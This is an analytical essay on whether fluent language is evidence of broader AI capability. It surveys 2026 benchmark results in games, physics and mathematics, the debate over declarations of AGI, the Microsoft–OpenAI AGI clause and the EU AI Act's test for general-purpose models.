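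Mahowald and colleagues thought word prediction alone was probably not enough for functional competence. They expected progress to come from separate mechanisms inside a network, like those Han and colleagues later found, and from connecting language models to other components, such as calculators. AI agents, which are models connected to software tools, now write and run programs to do their calculations.

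### Training on checkable answers

Evelina Fedorenko, one of the paper's co-authors, says in *The cost of thinking* (MIT News) that until recently she expected reasoning in neural networks to be "a long ways off". She changed her mind when reasoning models appeared. During reinforcement learning, such a model tries many ways of solving a problem with a known answer, and the steps that lead to a correct answer become more likely.

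Next-word prediction rewards a model for text that a person might have written, even if it contains a mistake. Reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem gives no reward for a wrong answer, however well written. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply when a computer can check the result.

Andrea Gregor de Varda, a researcher in Fedorenko's laboratory, gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. The models wrote the most tokens on the problems that took people longest. Yet their written steps often contained errors or nonsense even when the final answer was right, so the researchers suspect that the actual computation is not linguistic. GPT-3 showed the reverse pattern on peanut butter and feathers, where its writing was fluent but its answer was wrong.

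### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then plan a series of moves. The games came out in March 2026 (Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The best frontier system at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on how the testers connected it to the games.

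ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The other uses OpenAI's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

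| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the other is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Astra's score at low effort differed by 80 percentage points between the two set-ups, although its command of English was the same in both.

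About 500 members of the public had also played the games, and ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's software and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, so it was not succeeding by trying every possible move.

Astra wrote its notes in abbreviated forms rather than ordinary prose. In the entry "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", "P" is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. Other notes used an algebraic shorthand that the model had developed for a particular game. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

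### Research calculations in physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. They asked specialists for problems that were hard to guess and easy to verify. Many contributors changed the conditions of a calculation they had already published, so that the old answer no longer applied. A leading expert could typically solve a problem in a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

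One problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain black hole, a turning point in the exchange of information between the black hole and its surroundings. A published paper contains a similar calculation, but in five dimensions instead of the four this problem requires. A co-author of that paper needed about a day to adapt the equations and solve them numerically.

The agents could write and run programs, and they attempted every problem once with web search and once without it.

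| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost an average of $2.33 per problem. Astra failed one problem, which no other agent solved either. The problem requires finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and depends on a loose reading of the question. The researchers at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were correct.

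Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain differences of a few problems, but not the gap between 21 and 49. All five models write fluent English. Gemini and GLM found the five-dimensional paper on the Page time and used its formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. A reader who knew no physics could not have detected that mistake from the quality of the writing.

The scores without web search suggest that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, since some problems rely on formulas the researchers did not supply. Memory alone would not have been enough, because the answers were new. But the problems required known techniques and not much originality, and Chandra and colleagues compare them to exercises for graduate students starting research.

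### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems have also solved problems that no person had solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) traces the change from models mocked for their multiplication, through gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, to dozens of solved research problems in 2026. Chandra and colleagues report that these include the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, a Millennium Prize problem, and that in some other cases the person who prompted the agent had no formal mathematical expertise. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

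The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the results are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. Forty-two percent have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

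OpenAI's model fully solved about 6 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. That is an extraordinary result for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but the model still failed on most of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, although he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some.

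### Whether fluency tracked the change

The BLiMP score of a small model trained on as much language as a child encounters differed from people's by only three percentage points. With scores so close to the ceiling, BLiMP could not have measured models' progress from unreliable multiplication to proving new theorems. A harder test might well show that models' prose has improved since 2023, especially in languages with little training text, but an improvement comparable to the one in mathematics would be surprising.

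The ARC-AGI-3 results show the same pattern over a shorter period. In March 2026, the leading models were all fluent but none could learn the games, so inferring that ability from fluency would have been wrong for every one of them. By September, the same inference would have been right for Astra, but only because its other abilities had changed.

The record is also evidence against assuming that a fluent system has no other abilities. The failures of 2023 were good evidence that the language models of that time could not reason, but no one could tell from their fluency how long the weakness would last.

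### Riley's argument from neuroscience

Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, argued in The Verge in November 2025 that the weakness would be permanent. An excerpt in beSpacific's *Large language mistake* describes chatbots as systems that find correlations between tokens in a vast amount of text and predict what should come next. Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, reports the rest of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

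1. Human thinking is largely independent of language, as brain scans and people with aphasia show.
2. Large language models are models of language.
3. They therefore imitate how people communicate, which is separate from how people think.
4. So there is little reason to expect that better models of language will match or surpass human intelligence.

The first premise is well supported for adults. The problem is the step from the second premise to the third. People use separate brain networks for talking and calculating, but that doesn't show that text contains too little information for a neural network to learn to calculate. The blogger rollofthedice2 makes this objection in *The Larger Language Mistake* and points out that the neuroscientists Riley cites describe language as reflecting human thought. If sentences reflect thought, a system that learns to predict them may learn something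 about thought. The second premise is also incomplete, because developers now train models to get answers right as well as to predict text.

Riley also wrote that if you take language away from a language model, nothing is left. Han and colleagues came close to testing this by disabling models' grammar neurons. This barely affected the models' reasoning, although the models still had to read the questions.

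Riley also predicted that AI would only ever "remix and recycle" what people already know. The mathematical results are a good test of this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. The model therefore reused existing work, but Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative" and remarks that mathematicians themselves are known for applying a few tricks again and again.

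If remixing includes finding such connections, people do much of their best mathematics that way too, and it sets no obvious limit on AI. The solved problems disprove the stronger reading, that AI can't discover anything new. The solutions also didn't come mostly from searching for exceptions, since only 21 percent of the 372 results are counterexamples. Landymore also quotes the engineering professor David Cropley, who predicted that a language model "will always produce something average". That prediction has failed in mathematics, though it may or may not hold in art or fiction.

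The record does not contradict two of Riley's claims. The first is that AI would stay trapped in the vocabulary of its training data while people went on transforming how we understand the world. Solving a problem that mathematicians have already stated is different from inventing the concepts of a new theory, and Chandra and colleagues say that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The second comes from a later reply to critics, quoted by rollofthedice2, in which Riley claimed only that more linguistic data would not be enough to produce omniscient robots. Recent progress is consistent with this because it also came from reinforcement learning and software tools. But this second claim concerns only one method of training, and it no longer implies that neuroscience limits what language models can become.

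### Where abilities remain uneven

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do very well on some problems and fail unexpectedly on similar ones. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she describes a study by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. Such details made every model in the study perform substantially worse.

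Those models are older than Astra, and there is some evidence that the leading systems have improved in this respect. Chandra and colleagues gave their agents values for irrelevant as well as relevant physical quantities, and Astra still solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers did not compare versions of the problems with and without the irrelevant values, so this is weaker evidence than a repeat of Apple's experiment would be.

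Mitchell also warns that a model may have seen a test's questions in training. GPT-4 did much better on programming problems published before its training data ended than on later ones. This objection applies little to a proof of an open problem, since there was no solution to memorise.

Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This is too strong as a claim about average scores, because models that do better than others on one benchmark usually do better on the rest. But a user cannot infer from those correlations whether a model that has just solved one word problem will solve the next. Mitchell thinks that fluent first-person replies encourage people to see a chatbot as an individual mind, and people who see it that way may expect it to be as consistent as a person.

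In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly, since newer agents may do better.

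Chandra and colleagues describe a similar weakness in physics, based on experience rather than measurements. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, but current agents are not good at making this switch. When asked to propose new problems, the agents focus on details that people find dull.

This gap is what one would expect if much of the progress came from training on checkable answers. A reader can check a physics calculation against the solution, but a research paper has no answer key, so a reader without the relevant expertise has little to judge it by except how well it is written. People are therefore most tempted to treat fluency as evidence of capability on the tasks where AI systems have improved least.

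### Capable systems that do not talk

Some very capable AI systems produce no language at all. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists programs that play Go and predict protein shapes among the many unrelated technologies that people call AI. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned by playing against itself, and then beat the strongest programs of the time. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, a task that can otherwise take months of laboratory work.

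Neither system can answer a question in English, so both would score zero on a conversation test. Inability to converse therefore does not rule out exceptional ability in a particular field. This matters when assessing specific dangers, because a system could design harmful proteins without being able to discuss them.

If an assessor knows only that a system has had no training on language, it is reasonable to expect its abilities to be narrow. AlphaZero, which plays board games, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, cannot do each other's tasks. The systems with the broadest abilities so far all learned from large amounts of language, as Rothschild argued before most of the results of 2026. Astra fits that pattern, even though it received no verbal instructions on ARC-AGI-3.

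There are two reasons not to make this a rule. First, companies have put far more money and computing power into language models than into other routes to broad ability, so the record cannot show that the other routes would fail. Second, a system that learned from language does not have to produce it. A developer could connect one to software so that it output only moves in a game, commands to a machine or designs for a molecule. An observer who saw only Astra's moves in ARC-AGI-3 would have had no prose to judge and could easily have mistaken it for a program that only played games.

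## The evidence offered when people declare AGI

In 2026, four academics, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia each said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. All were talking about language models or systems built on them. They cited conversation, success at expert tasks and results outside language as evidence, but in very different proportions, and one of them gave almost no evidence.

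### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains) of cognitive abilities. They set no exact threshold, but say that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly does not. Johnson reports that they also reject the common requirements of perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working and superhuman ability.

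Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them is perfect or can do everything.
2. We infer this from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
4. Current language models perform at a human level, and often an expert level, across many domains.
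5. Therefore they have general intelligence too.

To support the fourth step, Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in tiers.

| Tier | What it includes | Whether language models had reached it by February 2026, according to Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
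| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people reach it |

Most of this case does not depend on the conversational tier. The best-known result in that tier is GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, which depended on a persona and involved few questions about knowledge or reasoning. A correct olympiad proof is better evidence of depth, and correct answers in several sciences are evidence of some breadth.

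Without conversation as evidence, the weakest part of the case would be creative and practical reasoning. Assessors often judge such work by reading it, so good prose could still influence them. Results since February have strengthened the rest of the case. AI systems have proved major conjectures, which arguably belongs in the superhuman tier, and GPT-6 Astra has learned games that come with no verbal instructions. The argument therefore depends less on conversation than it did when Chen and colleagues published it, but the new results do little to establish breadth in work that is hard to check.

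### Bodies, goals and speed of learning

Chen and colleagues answer a series of objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of these, along with replies from philosophers. One objection is that language models state falsehoods confidently, and Chen and colleagues respond that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. Another is that models need far more data than children do, and they respond that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if general capability includes unfamiliar tasks, a slow learner will be worse at them, so speed of learning matters to the conclusion.

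Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this a human-centred bias, since people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They add that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who replied, finds this puzzling because their own standard is human-centred. They start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and some of those tasks involve movement. Story's objection shows that the definition is loose but does not refute the argument, because "almost all" leaves room for exceptions.

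The objection about goals is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form independent goals, and compare them to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but speaks only when asked. Will Conner replies that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. He thinks the article merely asserts that intelligence and autonomy are separate. Astra later succeeded at games in which it had to discover the goal, which meets part of Conner's requirement, but the games' designers had chosen those goals.

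### Whether people and machines deserve the same inference

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who replied on Daily Nous, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour in machines as we do in people. He describes this as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best accounts for everything we know. When a person solves a problem, we also know that they have a human brain and had a human childhood. We know quite different things about a computer, so the best explanation for the same answer may be different.

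Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making imitation fruit. This is a good argument against relying on conversation, and it matches the fall in the likelihood ratio when fluent machines become common. But the shopper only has a reason to examine the apple, not to conclude that it is fake. With AI, a closer examination would include testing a model on new problems with checkable answers and experimenting on its internal circuits.

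Maudlin also appeals to a giant look-up table like Block's machine. When critics answer that the table would be larger than the universe, he replies that language models show an unintelligent system can be much smaller. That reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, that we have no alternative explanation for people's cognitive behaviour but do have one for a language model's, because engineers built the model and know that it works by statistical optimisation of token prediction. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

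Vannacci is right that we know much more about how language models came about. But a training objective explains little about how a network solves a particular problem, just as natural selection explains little about how a person does long division. Leon Bergen, who wrote the commentary with three others, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building capable systems. Vannacci's standard also has the odd consequence that the better engineers understood a machine, the harder it would be for the machine to qualify, whatever it could do.

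### The charge that language forges the evidence

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that treating fluency as evidence of thought is circular. Turing proposed humanlike conversation as a sign of thought, engineers now optimise systems to produce that sign, and evaluators then cite it as evidence of thought. Salvaggio points out that a person can give an impressive briefing on astrophysics without having mastered it, and that only a listener who knows the subject would notice. He would therefore say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves "as if it knows the law", but would not infer that it knows the law.

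This objection is strong against the conversational tier but much weaker against the expert tier. Salvaggio accepts that the distinction loses most of its force for computer code, which either runs or does not. The same is true of proofs. Salvaggio also claims that a model's apparent abilities come from the language in the prompt and from the reader's interpretation. But a prompt that states an open conjecture does not contain a proof of it, and a computer can check the proof without interpreting it as a person would.

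A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The suggested explanation is that models learn from written judgments, which omit the unwritten considerations that often decide a case. If so, a model could write an excellent legal opinion and still be bad at predicting what a court would do, and readers could not detect this weakness from the model's fluency.

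In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on a reply they published in *Nature*. They argue that identical outputs can come from very different processes. In one experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. This difference matters even if one cares only about performance, because the two methods will give different results on new cases.

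Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. Earlier definitions, such as one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, emphasised the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that success on familiar benchmarks does not establish this ability. That point still holds, but some of their examples are out of date. They wrote that models struggled with long tasks and had produced correct proofs only for isolated open problems, but agents now carry out long projects, and OpenAI alone has published results on hundreds of problems.

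*Nature*'s headline asked whether AI has human-level intelligence. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the commentary, objects to the question. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. This resembles Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale. Assessing each ability separately also has a practical advantage, because the assessor then has no reason to treat a model's prose as evidence of its other abilities.

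### The September statements

Greg Brockman was giving a personal opinion when he said, at the briefing for Astra's release on 3 September 2026, that OpenAI had reached AGI. Fried reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman suggested that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

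Almost none of the evidence Brockman mentioned involved conversation. When the interviewer remarked that AI had learned to talk like a human long ago, Brockman turned to whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He singled out Astra's ability to operate ordinary software. According to Information Age, he also announced on the day of the release that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". These are better kinds of evidence than fluency, but Brockman named no test that Astra had to pass, so no result could have counted against his belief.

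Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited Astra and mentioned that OpenAI had trained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Models trained with more computing power are usually more capable, but nobody can tell from the number of chips whether Astra can do any particular task.

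The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest is a reason to give his opinion little weight without evidence, though it does not make the claim false. He had already declared AGI once in 2026, and TechSpot (2026) reports that on that occasion he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Their popularity shows that people want to use them but not how broad their abilities are. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, answered the September post within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

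| Declaration | Conversation | Expert tasks | Results outside language | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February | First tier | Second tier | Neither tier requires any | None |
| Huang, earlier in 2026 | None | None | None | Popularity of AI agents |
| Brockman, September | Almost none | Some | Use of ordinary software, ARC-AGI-3 | None |
| Huang, September | None | None | None | Number of chips used in training |

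### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed the model against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society, which publishes a journal on the subject, concluded that neither Huang nor Brockman had defined AGI or specified a standard of evidence.

Many of the proposed tests have little to do with conversation. In the Coffee Test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In the Nilsson Employment Test, machines have to do the jobs people are paid to do. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

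For Turing's imitation game, the society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The results for Astra come mainly from expert tasks and computer use. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. Astra had therefore not reached the top of every test, but the percentages are not on a common scale, so they do not show that it is better at mathematics than at using a computer.

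The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. If one model excels at proofs and another at running a business, neither has shown that it can do both. Around the time of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but anyone who claims that Astra is generally intelligent needs evidence that Astra itself has the whole range of abilities.

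ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On average, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, so it met the efficiency requirement within those games. But the definition also covers human skills that the games don't test.

### When a declaration had legal force

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, a definition too vague to settle a dispute over such valuable rights.

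According to documents that The Information described, the two companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because this standard measures only profit, a narrow but very profitable product might meet it, even though a system that converses perfectly could fail to.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service would remain the only one offering OpenAI's models to software developers. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from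 an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, which was a good reason to have outsiders verify it.

The public wording that Willison collected gave the panel a role but did not specify what test it should use. The choice of test could have decided the outcome. The language models of early 2026 already qualified as AGI by Chen and colleagues' standard, but only months before, GPT-5 had fallen well short of the standard used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

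A declaration of AGI no longer needs a panel's verification. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Brockman said at the Astra briefing that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. He could welcome reporters to the "AGI era" without outside verification and without changing Microsoft's rights.

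### Scored abilities and paid work

Hendrycks and colleagues limit how much language can contribute to a declaration of AGI. Their ten equally weighted domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities drawn from more than a century of factor analysis. Reading and writing together form one domain worth 10 points, with 1 point for recognising letters and words and 3 each for reading comprehension, writing and English usage. A system that could only read and write, however well, would score at most 10 percent.

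| Part of the score | Maximum | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Writing alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten domains | 100 | 27 | 57 |
| All domains except reading and writing | 90 | 21 | 47 |

GPT-4 received full marks for writing but zero for reasoning about new problems. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher overall, but none of that gain came from writing and only 4 points came from reading and writing combined. Without the reading and writing domain, GPT-4 would score 23 percent of the remaining points and GPT-5 would score 52 percent, so the assessment of each model would change little.

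Language enters the score in other ways too. The tests of general knowledge and mathematics include questions in words, and the hearing domain gives 4 points for recognising speech and 3 for the quality of the system's voice. The equal weights are a choice rather than an empirical finding. A total can also hide a serious weakness, since a system could score 90 percent with no ability to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by reserving the term AGI for a score of 100 percent.

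They deliberately leave economic value out of their definition. Chen and colleagues likewise treat profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of what it is. OpenAI's charter does include economic value in its definition, so the weight given to language depends on the job. Fluency counts for a lot in customer service and very little in circuit board design. This approach usefully directs attention to finished work, but revenue is an imperfect measure of ability. A capable system may earn little while companies are still learning to use it, and a persuasive one may earn a lot before its buyers discover its mistakes.

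The two approaches can also lead to different judgments of the same limitation. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero on long-term memory storage, and they designed their tests to detect missing abilities that a system might work around. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system keeps memories in its parameters or in notes was a detail, and that notes had worked surprisingly well. If an assistant with good notes can do a year's work for an employer, it passes an economic test of memory but still lacks one of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues require.

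## Language as a criterion in regulation and company thresholds

Microsoft and OpenAI once tied valuable rights to a finding of AGI. The European Union's AI Act ties legal duties to whether a model is "general-purpose", which is a little easier to establish. Providers, the companies and other bodies that develop models and put them on the European market, must determine for themselves whether their models qualify. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, gave them a test that depends partly on whether a model can generate language. Laws in California and New York and the safety policies of leading AI companies use other measures, such as computing power, revenue or success at dangerous tasks.

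### The European entry test

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission points out that this definition gives providers no specific criteria to check. It considered a list of required capabilities unworkable because the models and their uses vary so much. It wanted conditions that are simple to check, since many organisations must decide whether the law applies to them, and it settled on two:

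1. The provider used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the model.
2. The model can generate language, images from text or video from text.

A model that meets both conditions is "indicatively" general-purpose, meaning that the Commission will normally treat it as such. Language includes speech as well as writing, and the Commission counts computer code as text. An agent that only writes commands for other software would therefore meet the second condition.

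The first condition combines a model's size with the amount of data it learned from, because the number of operations is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together. With a common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³.

The Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for generality, but prefers it for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

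The same approximation suggests that the compute condition matters more than the language condition in deciding which models count as general-purpose. OLMo-2 7B, the open model that Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier followed through training, wrote well-formed English after about 13 billion tokens, or 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about 180 times below the threshold. A test of language alone would have classed it as general-purpose from that early stage. It had passed the compute threshold by the end of its main run of about 4 trillion tokens, when it had used 1.7 × 10²³ operations.

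The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²². Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the draft would have created a presumption that providers had to rebut, while the final text has only an indicative criterion. The Commission explains that its earlier examples of models below 10²³ came from universities and non-profit research groups and were not typical of what the Act should cover. The higher threshold still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computing power, and another 126 that might have been.

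### Why the Commission chose language

The Commission's reason is that models trained to generate language can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. It adds that these models can typically do more kinds of tasks than other models. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range of capabilities, but includes them because they can produce varied content.

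The claim about the range of tasks is the one that matters for classification, and the evidence supports it: the AI systems with the broadest abilities so far all learned from large amounts of language. The claim that models use language to reason has weaker support. When Han and colleagues disabled the neurons that models relied on for grammar, the models reasoned almost as well as before.

The Commission's reason also applies better to what a model is trained on than to what it outputs. A program that reads text aloud generates language without reasoning about it. The Commission seems to recognise this, because in its one example of an in-scope model, it treats training on a broad range of natural language as a further sign of generality.

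### Exceptions in both directions

In exceptional cases, a model can meet the criterion but not be general-purpose because it can do only a narrow set of tasks, or fail the criterion but still be general-purpose because it can do a wide range. The Commission works through ten examples, eight of which appear in the table.

| Example | Training operations | What the criterion indicates | The Commission's conclusion |
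|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Likely general-purpose |
| Text model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose if it can do little else |
| Reading text aloud | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose if it can do little else |
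| Composing music with lyrics | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose if it can do little else |
| Sound effects, with some poor speech | 10²⁴ | General-purpose | Not general-purpose if it can do little else |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Modelling the weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |

The transcription model meets both conditions because it produces text and has ten times the required computing power. But its text only repeats what somebody has said, and if transcribing is all it does well, the Commission would exclude it under the exception. The chess and weather models have the same computing power but fail the second condition because they don't generate language, images from text or video from text. Their abilities are also too narrow for them to be in scope.

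The Commission treats the sound-effects model as generating language, although its speech does not stay consistent over even a brief conversation. The second condition therefore depends on the kind of output a model produces, not how fluent it is. This makes the condition easy to check, but it also means a provider neither gains nor loses by having a more articulate model.

In six of the ten examples, the criterion wrongly classifies a model as general-purpose, and the Commission has to correct it by looking at what the model can do. Two of these six are models that sharpen images and fill in their missing parts. The Commission picked the examples to explain its rule, so they can't be used to estimate how often the rule fails in practice. None of the ten illustrates the opposite exception, a broadly capable model that the criterion misses. There may have been no obvious candidate, but the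 provider of such a model would have little guidance from the examples.

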